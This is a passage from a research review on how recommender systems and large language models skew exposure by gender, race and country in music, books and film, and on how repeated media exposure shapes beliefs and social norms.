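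The correction reduced accuracy by 4.9% on average with a shift of seven, and by 15% with a shift of 20. However, feedback can entrench a correction as well as a skew. As the rounds went on, the retrained system started to recommend more women by itself, so the re-ranker had fewer artists to move.

That result depends on simulated users who played everything in their top ten, so each woman the re-ranker promoted gained plays. Real listeners might skip her, and the system would then learn to recommend her less.

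Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer simulated more realistic user behaviour on a later Last.fm dataset in which 21.7% of the artists were women. Some simulated users played each song with a probability of one half, some tended to stop before the end of the list, and some were also 10% more likely to play songs by men. Over five rounds, the re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the user behaviour did.

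Women's exposure also changed little from round to round. It stayed nearly constant under one of the two algorithms and fluctuated without a clear trend under the other. This is further evidence against steady amplification, although five rounds are few and the simulated prejudice was mild.

Of the re-ranking methods, moving men down by seven places raised women's overall exposure most. An established method called FA\*IR, which changes a list only when the share of women is statistically significantly below a target, raised it least, less even than moving a single woman to the top of each list. Without correction, women's exposure was also more concentrated on a few artists than men's was, but FA\*IR did narrow that difference.

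### The 2026 audit of YouTube

The streaming data in these studies date from 2020 or earlier, and the studies don't test recommenders built on large language models. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, from April 2026, examines a current platform, but it concerns the gender of viewers, not creators.

The audit used 160 automated accounts. Half mainly watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, which the study codes as male. The other half mainly watched how-to and style videos and personal vlogs, which it codes as female. About a fifth of every account's viewing was news and politics. After ten training videos, each account followed YouTube's recommendations for 150 steps and clicked according to a fixed rule.

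Political content made up 17.2% of the female-coded accounts' recommendations in the last 50 steps, modestly more than the 13.4% for the male-coded accounts. Law and crime accounted for 18% of the political videos that male-coded accounts received, against 9% for female-coded accounts.

Because the researchers kept other conditions the same, the difference in viewing habits probably caused the difference in recommendations. It is less clear that this amounts to gender bias, because a woman who watches gaming videos would resemble a male-coded account, and the experiment never varied the accounts' declared gender. The experiment also didn't measure whether women who make videos reach fewer viewers than men who do.

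The study then divided the process into stages to look for feedback. The political topics in an account's recommendations at one stage predicted the topics it clicked on at the next, with a standardised coefficient of 0.45. This is weak evidence about human choice, since the accounts followed a preset rule and could click only on what YouTube offered.

Clicks also predicted later recommendations. The coefficient was 0.36 for an account's own clicks and about the same for the clicks of other accounts in its cluster. This fits collaborative filtering, but the study formed the clusters from accounts that had received many of the same videos, so accounts in a cluster were likely to get similar recommendations anyway. The regressions are consistent with a feedback loop but can't show how much it affected later recommendations.

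### What is known about race

The best-known evidence of racial harm comes from search engines. *Search and Society* (Mitra, 2024) describes search results that sexualised women of colour and query suggestions that repeated racist stereotypes, problems that the information scholar Safiya Noble brought to wide attention. This evidence of representational harm shows that a ranking system can demean a group. It does not measure how often a music or book service recommends the group's work, and a company could remove every offensive result without changing that rate.

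Some Black creators have reported that social platforms give their posts less reach than similar posts by white creators. Such reports can draw attention to a problem that outsiders could not have noticed, but creators can't easily identify the cause because they see only their own audience figures. A fall in views might come from the recommender, moderation, a change in the audience or the post itself. Testing the complaint would require figures on how often a platform showed each post to users, for many creators whose race was known.

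A simulation suggests how such a loss could occur without any prejudice against a minority's work. In *Authenticity and exclusion*, Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024) modelled researchers on a social network, about 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Both groups were equally interested in professional posts but differed in their other interests, as people might in their taste in music. The recommender resembled parts of the one Twitter used, and it could show fewer of someone's professional posts if their other posts drew a weak response.

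In the model's average settings, each person's interest is 0.5 in professional topics, 0.4 in their own group's favourite topic and 0.1 in the other group's. If people post about topics in those proportions and respond to posts with those probabilities, a rough calculation gives response rates of 42% for posts from their own group and 33% for posts from the other group, even though they respond equally to both groups' professional posts.

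The two groups respond equally weakly to each other's posts, but the majority makes up four-fifths of the audience. A majority member's posts therefore get a 40% response on average, and a minority member's get 35%. If the recommender shows an author's posts to fewer users when that author gets a weaker response, minority members' professional posts lose reach along with their other posts.

In the full simulation, minority researchers' professional posts were less visible, and the recommender widened the gap over time. Minority members with interests closer to the majority's did better, which gives people a reason to hide what sets them apart. Even on the topics the minority cared about most, majority users saw less of minority researchers' posts than of similar posts by majority researchers.

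In one version of the model, people also had a 40% or 50% chance of following someone in their own group but only a 10% chance of following someone in the other. This limits a minority's potential audience before any ranking begins. However, the model contains no data on race, and its groups could stand for many other divisions. The mechanism could operate on a real platform, but the model does not establish that it does. A music service might avoid the mechanism by scoring each song separately rather than relying on an artist's overall record.

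None of the book, music and film studies in the table reports exposure by race. Ekstrand and Kluver leave ethnicity to future work, and so do Epps-Darling and colleagues. These studies therefore can't show whether cultural recommenders increase, pass on or reduce racial skew. One finding cited in the Spotify study goes against the claim of harm. Before the Billboard charts counted streaming, hip-hop shared online had a more racially diverse set of artists than hip-hop on those charts. But this finding compares the internet with older media and does not isolate the effect of recommendations.

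Lack of access is one reason for the gap. Mitra points out that very few fairness studies use logs from real search systems, because companies control both the systems and the data. The Spotify study was possible because two of its three authors worked at the company. An outsider can collect recommendations with automated accounts, as the YouTube audit did, but would still need to know the race of thousands of creators.

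### The trouble with labels

Gender is easier to study than race because some public databases record it, though poorly. The international library file that Ekstrand and Kluver used has only "male", "female" and "unknown", so it omits or mislabels non-binary authors. They could assign an author gender to only about 35% of Goodreads books, and they don't know whether the remaining books have a different gender balance.

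Music databases have similar gaps. The Last.fm studies took artists' gender from MusicBrainz, a public music encyclopedia, and left out bands, which have no single gender. In the larger of the two collections, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer found only 950 artists with a non-binary or other gender out of almost 437,000, too few for a meaningful result. In Spotify's commercial data, non-binary artists were in the same category as artists of unknown gender. Artists may also change how they describe themselves during their careers, but databases often keep the old label.

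Software can guess the missing labels, but the errors distort the results. Northwestern University's *women are underrepresented in the music industry* (2019) describes an algorithm that could tell whether a man or a woman had made a song more than 90% of the time. But in a catalogue where 25% of artists are women, a tool that is right 90% of the time for both sexes would label 30% of artists as women, and a quarter of those would be men.

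Errors in gender labels tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose women average 80 listeners for every 100 that men get. If a quarter of the artists labelled as women are men, the average for that labelled group rises to 85, and an audit could miss part of the inequality.

Names and photographs are unreliable evidence of how people identify racially, and categories that make sense in the United States may not fit musicians in Brazil or India. Ekstrand and Kluver reject guessing even gender, because it relies on stereotypes and because face-recognition software classifies lighter-skinned people more accurately. Asking creators directly would be better, but many are dead or hard to reach, and Mitra warns that collecting more personal data can increase surveillance of groups that already face too much of it.

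The lack of race labels also makes it harder to correct for gender without harming racial minorities. Men perform nearly all the rap on Spotify, and many leading rappers are Black. A re-ranker that moved every man down a mixed playlist could therefore move many Black artists down. Without data on race, a service could report better exposure for women and not know whether Black musicians had lost exposure as a result.

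## What has been measured for non-Western and local content

Local content is work from the user's own country. Non-Western content usually means work from outside North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Nigerian music is both local and non-Western for a listener in Lagos. For a listener in Berlin, it is non-Western but not local, and German rap is local but Western. Most studies of recommenders measure only the local share, so they could show an improvement in every European country even if nobody there heard any more music from Africa or Asia.

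### A hundred rounds of simulated listening

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, tested whether a feedback loop gradually pushes local music out. They took listening records from 2018 and 2019 for about 12,000 Last.fm users and 100,000 tracks, and labelled each track with its artist's country. In each of 100 rounds, a recommender gave every user a list of ten new tracks. The simulation added one of the ten to the user's profile, slightly favouring those near the top, and the recommender retrained on the enlarged data. The researchers repeated this with six models, none of which used a large language model. One of the six offered everyone the most popular tracks.

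At the start, local music made up 18% of the average user's listening. By the last round, it made up about 11% of the recommendations from NeuMF, a neural-network recommender, a relative drop of 39.7% from users' original listening. The share of US music was 17.0% higher in relative terms. Users' profiles changed about half as much as the recommendations because they still contained the original listening.

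| Model | Local music in recommendations | US music in recommendations | Average change in a user's country mix (0 to 1) | Accuracy at the start (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
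| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% | 0.12 | 0.26 |

In this simulation, the models that predicted users' listening more accurately also kept more local music, though six models with default settings are too few to establish a rule. NeuMF was the least accurate of the five personalised models, so a service that compared their accuracy would have had little reason to choose it.

ItemKNN, an item-based filter like the one tested on books, kept the average local share almost unchanged, but it distorted individual users' mix of countries more than any other model except the popularity list. This can happen because gains for some users cancel out losses for others in the average. Suppose two Finns each play 20% Finnish music, 40% American music and 40% music from elsewhere. After the simulation, one has 40% Finnish music, 30% American music and 30% from elsewhere. The other has no Finnish music, 50% American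 music and 50% from elsewhere. The averages are still 20%, 40% and 40%, even though both listeners' mixes have changed.

Lesota and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each user's original mix and final mix to catch such changes. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It is never negative, so opposite changes can't cancel out. The two Finns score 0.03 and 0.11, an average of 0.07, while the average for ItemKNN's users was 0.12. Changes in different countries also cancelled out. Under ItemKNN, the local share of profiles rose by 28.5% among Polish users and fell by 15% among British ones.

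Under NeuMF, the local share of profiles also fell unevenly, by about 3% for Americans, 47% for Poles, 57% for Italians and 67% for Japanese users, of whom there were only 101. Under most of the models, the US share rose significantly in only a few countries, so Lesota and colleagues infer that music from countries other than the US was gradually replacing local music. They suggest that local music may decline because its share is low to begin with, and not necessarily because one country dominates.

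Over successive rounds of the loop, the local share of recommendations drifted further from its original level with NeuMF and MultiVAE, but seemed to be returning to that level with ItemKNN and BPR. However, as in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, every new track in a profile came from a recommendation, which is the harshest setting in the earlier formula.

### The same question on a streaming service

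In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024), Matrosova, Louail and colleagues doubted that Last.fm users were typical. They repeated a 2022 study by Lesota and others, which tested the recommendation algorithms NeuMF and ItemKNN on Last.fm data without a feedback loop. They then ran the same test on data from Deezer, a streaming service where three of the six authors worked. The Deezer data cover one month of listening in 2019 by 30,000 people, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil.

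A user's bias score is the local share of their recommendations minus the local share of their listening, and the system's bias is the average score over all users. For example, someone who plays 30% local music and gets four local tracks in a list of ten scores +0.10. NeuMF's fall from 18% to 11% in the simulation would be −0.07. Because the measure is an average, it can miss the kind of distortion that ItemKNN produced. It also compares recommendations with past listening, so it leaves out any skew already present in that listening.

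On the Last.fm data, the results resembled those of the original study. In all three countries, NeuMF recommended less local music than people played. ItemKNN recommended more in Germany and Brazil and slightly less in France. On the Deezer data, with the same settings, both models recommended more local music in every country than people played.

Seven of the ten most-streamed tracks among French Deezer users were by French artists, compared with one of the ten among French Last.fm users, whose favourites were mostly older British rock and trip hop. In Brazil, local music's share of listening was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts who like to organise their music collections, many of whom speak English. Deezer's users may be unusual in other ways, but they are probably closer to the general public.

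The measured bias also depended on the training data. When Matrosova and colleagues trained the models on one country's Last.fm users at a time, NeuMF's bias in Germany became positive and ItemKNN's bias in Brazil became negative. One possible reason is that a collaborative filter can recommend only tracks in its training data, and data from German users alone omits tracks played only by people abroad.

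List length could also reverse the result. In one test, NeuMF under-recommended local music in lists of up to 45 tracks and over-recommended it in lists of 50 or more. Randomness in training could do the same. The researchers trained each model 20 times, and for French users some versions of NeuMF favoured local music while others disfavoured it.

These results don't refute the 2024 simulation, because Matrosova and colleagues didn't test a feedback loop. But the simulation drew on the same Last.fm collection, used ten-item lists and trained every model on data from all countries together. Feedback can magnify a bias for or against local music, so a simulation that started from Deezer's data might have found local music gaining.

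Brazil had the strongest bias towards local music in almost every Deezer test, perhaps because many Brazilian users play little else. This is evidence against the idea that collaborative filters inevitably push out non-Western music, although it comes from only one country, which has a large music industry.

### Who counts as a local artist

Matrosova and colleagues also compared three sets of country labels for artists: MusicBrainz's, which both Last.fm studies used, and Deezer's labels for country of origin and main country of activity. The two Deezer labels can differ when a musician grows up in one country and becomes famous in another. French artists accounted for 34% of labelled streams in France by country of origin, 38% by MusicBrainz and 50% by country of activity. In Germany, NeuMF's bias was negative with activity labels and positive with origin labels.

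Many streams had no label. The last column of the table uses the MusicBrainz figures to show how much these streams could change the result. The lower number is the result if every unlabelled stream was of foreign music, and the higher number is the result if every one was of local music.

| Deezer users in | Streams with a country label | Local share of labelled streams | Possible local share of all streams |
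|---|---|---|---|
| France | 75–76% | 34–50% | 29–53% |
| Germany | 60–69% | 30–40% | 23–54% |
| Brazil | 36–41% | 37–48% | 14–76% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the range for Brazil is too wide to show whether Brazilians mostly hear Brazilian music. Dropping unlabelled tracks, as the original study did, assumes that they resemble the labelled ones. They may not, because MusicBrainz depends on volunteers, who are more likely to document music they know. MusicBrainz gave no genre even for the rapper Jul, who was among the most-streamed artists on Deezer in France.

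Even a correct country label can be a poor indicator of a song's culture. In the French data, David Guetta's "Say My Name" counts as local music, although its lyrics are mainly in English. Lesota and colleagues also warn that an artist's country may not match a song's language or musical tradition.

### Whether local music is losing ground

The evidence is mixed on whether local music is in general decline, as it should be if global platforms were simply replacing local culture with American culture. Research on pop charts cited by Matrosova and colleagues found that the American share rose quickly from the 1960s, long before streaming, and more slowly from the 1990s. Explanations for the slowdown include cheaper production on CD, MTV's local channels and radio quotas in countries such as France.

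More recent download figures are mixed. According to WIPO's *The Sound of Diversity* (2025), a report from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the domestic share of iTunes downloads between 2013 and 2022 rose in Japan, Italy, Germany and South Africa but fell in the United Kingdom, Brazil, Spain, Belgium, Australia and Mexico. The report counts a track as domestic if it was first released in the country, regardless of the artist's origin. By 2022 most listeners had moved from downloads to streaming, so the people still buying downloads may not have been typical. That could be one reason why Brazil's domestic share fell in these figures even though recommenders favoured local music there in the Deezer tests.

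*Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* notes that local artists have remained predominant in Italy as listening on platforms has grown. IFPI (2026), the record companies' trade body, also reports that local music communities are growing, though it has an interest in presenting streaming as good for musicians everywhere.

Americans are listening to somewhat more music in languages other than English. English-language music made up 86% of American music consumption in the first quarter of 2026, down from 88.1% a year earlier, according to *Beyond English* (2026) by Luminate, a company that compiles music sales and streaming data. Spanish reached a record 9.5%, which leaves about 4.5% for all other languages combined. American artists still had about two-thirds of streams. Language is an imperfect sign of an artist's origin, since many Nigerian stars sing in English and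 many American stars sing in Spanish.

Shared language and migration help explain which foreign music succeeds. WIPO's *International Music Trade* (2025) cites Latin American artists in Spain and Bollywood songs among Indians abroad. Such music can spread through families and communities whether or not a recommender promotes it.

These figures are evidence against the idea that Western music simply dominates, but they don't show that recommenders are harmless. None of them separates the effect of recommendations from the effects of migration, marketing or public policy. A recommender could also slow the growth of local music without stopping it. And when Germans or Italians listen to more of their own musicians, music from outside the West doesn't benefit.

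Evidence on genres is just as hard to interpret. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026), a study of web searches, found that pop accounted for 53% of genre labels attached to music searches worldwide, hip-hop for 13% and Latin music for 11%. Hip-hop and R&B drew relatively more attention in Africa and North America, but the labels don't show whether African users were searching for African or American rappers. *Analysis of a Spotify Collaboration Network for Small-World Properties* (2025) found that filmi, the music of Indian cinema, and funk carioca, from Rio de Janeiro, were among the most common genres for the Spotify artists in its data, but not for those who had topped a chart. Mandopop and German hip-hop were common among the chart-topping artists. A genre can therefore have many artists in a catalogue but few hits, though this comparison doesn't show whether the recommender is responsible.

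### What language models recommend

A large language model can name music or films from its training text without any record of what people in a country play, so its gaps depend on who has written about culture and in which language. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral for the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other kinds of musician, and then for each one's country. The lists were mostly Western, with especially many Americans. They included some musicians from South America but almost none from Asia or Africa.

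Kruspe also had the models rate the music of every country for qualities such as creativity, complexity and tradition. Western countries again scored highest on almost everything. The main exception was tradition, where India scored higher, possibly because Indian music appears in the training text more often as folklore than as pop. Changing the language of the prompt made little difference. Spanish prompts slightly favoured Spain and South America, but Chinese prompts did not consistently favour China.

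Asking for the top 100 singers is partly asking for the most famous ones, and Kruspe acknowledges that users may expect such a list. Asking a model to choose for a particular person is a better test of recommendation. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B a fixed list of 500 highly rated films and asked it to choose 20 for a user, whom the prompt described in a few words or not at all.

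| User in the prompt | Western films among those recommended |
|---|---|
| No description | 91.3% |
| "An American" | 94.0% |
| "A Muslim" | 85.3% |
| "A Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "A Japanese" | 22.0% |
| "An African" | 96.0% |

Whether 91.3% is a skew depends on how many of the 500 films were Western. The list contained at least about 15 non-Western films, because the Japanese user received that many, but a user with no description received fewer than two on average. Andre and colleagues call the African result anomalous and suggest that it may come from the training data. It could also mean that the list contained hardly any African films, which no ranking method could have fixed.

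Newer models show a similar default for music. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, repeatedly asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the best album ever. The answers included only two albums, both by British bands: Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* and the Beatles' *Abbey Road*. Telling the model that the user was Spanish produced the same two albums and nothing from Spain. When the user was Nigerian, an album by the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti appeared, but Pink Floyd's still made up 74% to 80% of the answers. Information about taste could have more effect than nationality, as when mentioning a liking for Miles Davis moved one of his albums into first place.

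In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which film they preferred in each of thousands of pairs. The 200 films included 80 that critics admire but that never became major box-office hits, 12 of them in English, and 80 hits without critical standing, 69 of them in English. The models preferred the critics' films in between 66% and 88% of pairings with the hits, and larger models favoured them more than smaller ones from the same company did. Three of the five highest-ranked films overall were Asian: *Spirited Away*, *Yojimbo* and the Bengali film *Pather Panchali*.

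Language models don't always rank the most popular or most American work first. But the critics' canon that Jee and Shaw used leans towards Western Europe and North America, and the Asian films in it are ones that Western critics already admire. The rankings also depended on the question. Different ways of asking for a preference produced rankings that correlated at about 0.85, but when the researchers asked four of the models which film they would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the preference rankings was only about 0.3. A model that ranks *Pather Panchali* highly therefore won't necessarily recommend it to someone choosing a film to watch.

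Tests outside the arts have also given conflicting results. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that small open models recommended universities in only 17% to 48% of countries. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that language models asked for academic papers showed no significant bias towards authors from developed countries, and recommended slightly more authors from developing countries than their real share. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that direct comparisons can mislead because studies use different tasks, prompts and measures.

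A more basic problem is that a model may lack information about the works it would need to recommend. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are accurate about people and events prominent in the Global North, but omit or invent their equivalents from regions with less presence online. A streaming service can prevent invented titles by restricting the model to its catalogue, but the model may still have little information about many of the songs in it.

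### Music that is missing before ranking begins

The recommender studies contain very little African, South Asian or Indigenous work. Lesota and colleagues reported separate results only for countries with at least 100 users and 1,000 tracks in their data. Fifteen countries qualified, none of them in Africa or South Asia. American artists received 45% of all listening in the data, although American users did only 14% of it. Brazilian and Japanese artists together received about 2.5%. Artists from all other countries outside the fifteen received 7%, a figure that combines Spain and Ireland with India and all of Africa.

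Indigenous music is even harder to find in such data because a country label doesn't identify it. A Sámi singer from Norway and a Norwegian pop star both count as local to a listener in Oslo. If a recommender replaced the Sámi singer with the pop star, the local share would not change.

Cleaning the data removes more of the least-heard music, so the test excludes the work most at risk of neglect. Lesota and colleagues dropped tracks that people had played only once and interactions with no country information, then kept only users and tracks with at least five interactions. Collaborative filters need a minimum like this because they can't learn who might like a song that almost nobody has played.

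Missing or vague descriptions cause a related problem for systems that match songs by their attributes. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Heard?*, a paper mainly about software that generates music, observe that datasets often group very different traditions under "world" or "ethnic" while dividing Western dance music into narrow subgenres such as melodic house. They also found that datasets rarely record a piece's region, instruments or performance context. If Moroccan Gnawa music and Japanese taiko drumming have the same label, a recommender that relies on labels will treat them as close substitutes. A Gnawa fan who is recommended taiko may skip it, and the system may then rank all "world" music lower.

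Software that analyses the sound itself could fill some of these gaps, but it is weakest on the same music. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Voices of Civilizations*, found that even leading audio models performed poorly on under-represented traditions, which earlier tests had mostly left out. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) describes audio generators that are trained on mostly Western data and perform worse on other traditions. In *UniVerse* (2026), a benchmark that includes folk music, adding a correct fact could make a model's answer worse. When researchers gave a model the fact that a piece by the Yi people came from the Honghe Hani and Yi Autonomous Prefecture in China, it classified the piece as Hani.

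Better labels would therefore have to come partly from people who know the music. Matrosova and colleagues think researchers should improve country labels before testing more recommenders, and advise checking every result against several sources. Mehta and colleagues recommend replacing "world music" with specific names and documenting who made each recording and where. They also want communities to decide how others may use sacred or sensitive recordings, and some of these perhaps should not be recommended at all.

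## How repeated exposure changes shared beliefs and norms

A skewed list causes a representational harm only if it lowers a group's standing, which depends on what people believe about the group. Exposure could change those beliefs in two ways. A listener who sees few women among recommended guitarists may conclude that few women play the guitar. She may also conclude that other people think of the guitar as a man's instrument, and act on that even if she disagrees. Researchers have studied the first with image searches and the second mainly with radio.

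### What people learn from a page of pictures

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations with US employment statistics. The images matched the statistics fairly closely, but they slightly exaggerated the majority sex in many occupations and slightly under-represented women overall. An occupation with equal numbers of men and women would have had about 45% women in its images.

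To test whether such pictures affect beliefs, they asked American online workers to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. Other questions, about each job's prestige and prospects, helped to disguise the purpose. Two weeks later, the same people saw a page of images with a manipulated share of women, and answered again straight away. In percentage points, the results fit this equation:

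new estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the images

Someone who first guessed 30% would be expected to answer about 32% after seeing a page of pictures with 10% women, and about 38% after a page with 90% women. Raising the share of women in the pictures by 80 points therefore raises the expected estimate by less than six points. But people already had well-founded beliefs before they saw the pictures, since the real shares explained about 72% of the variation in their first estimates.

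In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans pages of images of people in little-known jobs, namely chandlers (candle makers), drapers (cloth sellers), perukers (wig makers) and lapidaries (gem cutters). On some pages 90% of the people were men, and on others half were. Before seeing the images, participants mostly guessed that a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, they named a woman as more likely 31% of the time for jobs with male-dominated pages and 58% of the time for jobs with balanced ones.

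Participants also chose between a man and a woman for an imaginary job. The balanced pages made them about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman, and the change in their idea of a typical worker statistically explained about two-thirds of that effect. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, pages showing mostly women shifted choices towards women.

These effects are large partly because a page of photographs is the best evidence available to someone who has never heard of a peruker, or wigmaker. Most listeners have heard thousands of songs, so the results for familiar jobs are probably a closer comparison for music in general. But a listener who is new to a genre may know as little about its musicians as the participants knew about perukers.

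Vlasceanu and Amodio propose a cycle in which an unequal society produces skewed search results, which then reinforce the inequality. They found that searches for "person" returned a higher proportion of men in countries with more gender inequality, first across 37 countries and then across 52. This supports the first half of the cycle, and their experiments support the second, but the study did not follow anyone through the whole cycle. Rohrbach et al. (2026) found only mixed evidence that Google under-represents women in image searches about politics, although women consistently appeared less often than men. Kay and colleagues found that people rated search results as better when the images matched the stereotype for the job. This is another reason to expect a cycle, because a system that learned from such ratings would learn to supply stereotypes.

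In both sets of experiments, the researchers decided what people saw, but in *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) let participants do their own searching. The 423 participants, a representative sample of the American population, each looked up either 22 occupations or 22 unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Of those who looked up occupations, one group used Google Images and another looked for written descriptions in Google News. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

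People who had searched for images gave ratings that were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. If the scale is read as a ratio of men to women, that is like moving from 60% men to 63%. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. The result replicated the same team's earlier experiment, which had a nearly identical design but no control group.

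The task took about 35 minutes, and participants rated each occupation just after a search. Three days later, they repeated a test of how quickly they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues consider this result only suggestive, because scores on the test were less stable across their experiments and psychologists dispute its reliability. The test also measured reaction speed, so it doesn't show that participants' stated beliefs lasted.

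*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that working women in the United States look younger than working men in online images, including Google's, although they are not systematically younger. In an experiment, 459 Americans found a picture of either a woman or a man for an occupation and then guessed the age of its workers. Those who had found a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years younger on average than those who had found a picture of a man.

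Most of that gap can't be attributed to the pictures, because participants chose them. Someone who thinks of dancers as young women will probably pick a picture of a young woman. In the control group, which saw no pictures of workers, people who thought an occupation was mostly female already guessed an age 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. Searching for images widened this difference by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect. The paper also describes a preference for hiring younger women and older men, but the evidence is a correlation across 54 occupations, which doesn't show that the images caused the preference.

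The same team had ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o mini, write almost 40,000 résumés. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model then scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women, although young women outscored young men. The test used an old model and did not measure what its users come to believe. But it suggests that skewed media could lead to unequal treatment without changing people's beliefs, since an employer could simply follow the scores.

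All these experiments concern occupations, and the picture searches make a person's apparent sex obvious. In music, listeners can usually guess a singer's sex from the voice, but not the sex of the drummer, songwriter or producer. Guilbeault and colleagues found that written descriptions, which can leave gender out, had no measurable effect on people's ratings. A skew among producers might therefore mean less work for women without giving listeners any impression of who produces music.

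### Knowing what other people know

A social norm is a shared idea of what people do or ought to do, and people follow it partly because they expect others to. Suppose a promoter admires a metal band led by a woman but believes that metal fans want to see men, so she books a band of men. The fans might be happy with either, but if each assumes that the others want men, nobody complains and the norm survives. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it.

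Changing one person's mind in private may not be enough to break such a norm. People may not act on the truth about others' opinions if they think everyone else is still mistaken, as Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, a paper on women's activism in Kyrgyzstan. The promoter needs to know what the fans like and to expect the fans to know this about each other. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A public broadcast can come close to creating common knowledge because listeners know that others are listening.

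A field experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico, tested how much this matters. In 2013, a researcher working with UNESCO arranged for villagers to hear a 57-minute drama about a loving husband who becomes violent. The village had no radio station, so the drama went out over a loudspeaker on the town hall. Slopes blocked the sound in some areas. Randomly chosen households there received the drama on a CD, with hints that it was an exclusive preview. Within the loudspeaker's range, randomly chosen households received invitations to listen together in a cafeteria. All listeners heard the same drama, but only some knew that their neighbours were hearing it too.

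Surveys over the next few days reached 340 people in 200 households. Those who received the CD answered much like people outside the loudspeaker's range who had received nothing. Compared with the CD group, people invited to the cafeteria were about 0.65 standard deviations more likely to think their community saw violence against women as a serious problem. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group, and about 16 points more likely to say they would raise their children to share housework equally. But they were more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, perhaps because the broadcast had made the extent of the violence common knowledge.

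The script stated what the citizens of Quialana believed, so the CD group also heard about the norm. Hearing a claim about the neighbours was apparently not enough unless listeners knew that the neighbours had heard it too. The loudspeaker alone also changed people's perceptions, but the evidence that it changed their intended or actual behaviour was weaker.

The experiment has important limits. It took place in one village, and hills determined which households were within range, although households in the two areas were similar on the characteristics measured. Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, so discussion afterwards may explain part of the effect. People may also have changed only what they were willing to tell an interviewer. This matters less in a study of norms, because what people feel able to say in public is part of the norm.

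Public information doesn't reliably change behaviour on every subject. In *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter for electoral accountability?*, Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) say the evidence is mixed on whether information campaigns help citizens elect better politicians.

A longer experiment in Rwanda compared changes in norms with changes in personal beliefs. Radio had helped to incite the genocide there in 1994. Ten years later, in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck tested a radio soap opera about two fictional communities in conflict, written to encourage reconciliation. Paluck sorted twelve communities into similar pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the soap opera and the other to a drama about health. In each community, 40 people met once a month for a year and heard four 20-minute episodes each time.

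The programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs. Listeners were no more likely than the health group to believe that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, which was the opposite of what the writers intended.

Their answers about norms changed more. After a year of the programme, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. In private interviews, both groups agreed that there was mistrust in their community. In front of their neighbours, 39% of the health group's comments about mistrust denied that it existed, compared with 7% of the other group's. Paluck also reports changes in behaviour,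 including more open dissent and cooperation.

Norms and beliefs are harder to tell apart than these results suggest. Paluck counts "It is naive to trust" as a statement about norms, although it could equally be a personal belief, and advice to one's own children is partly a personal choice. Everyone also listened in a group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of hearing it together. The Mexican experiment is better evidence for separating those effects, while the Rwandan one is better evidence that months of listening can lead to change.

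Both dramas were meant to change norms, whereas recommenders mostly deliver ordinary entertainment. *The media or the message* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2022) provides evidence on ordinary programming. The researchers gave radios to 800 women in parts of Burkina Faso where stations carried their usual programmes. These women's use of contraception fell by 5.2 percentage points, mainly among those who wanted fewer children. Because those women had the most reason to use contraception, the researchers infer that radio increased the pressure to behave like the majority, who did not use it.

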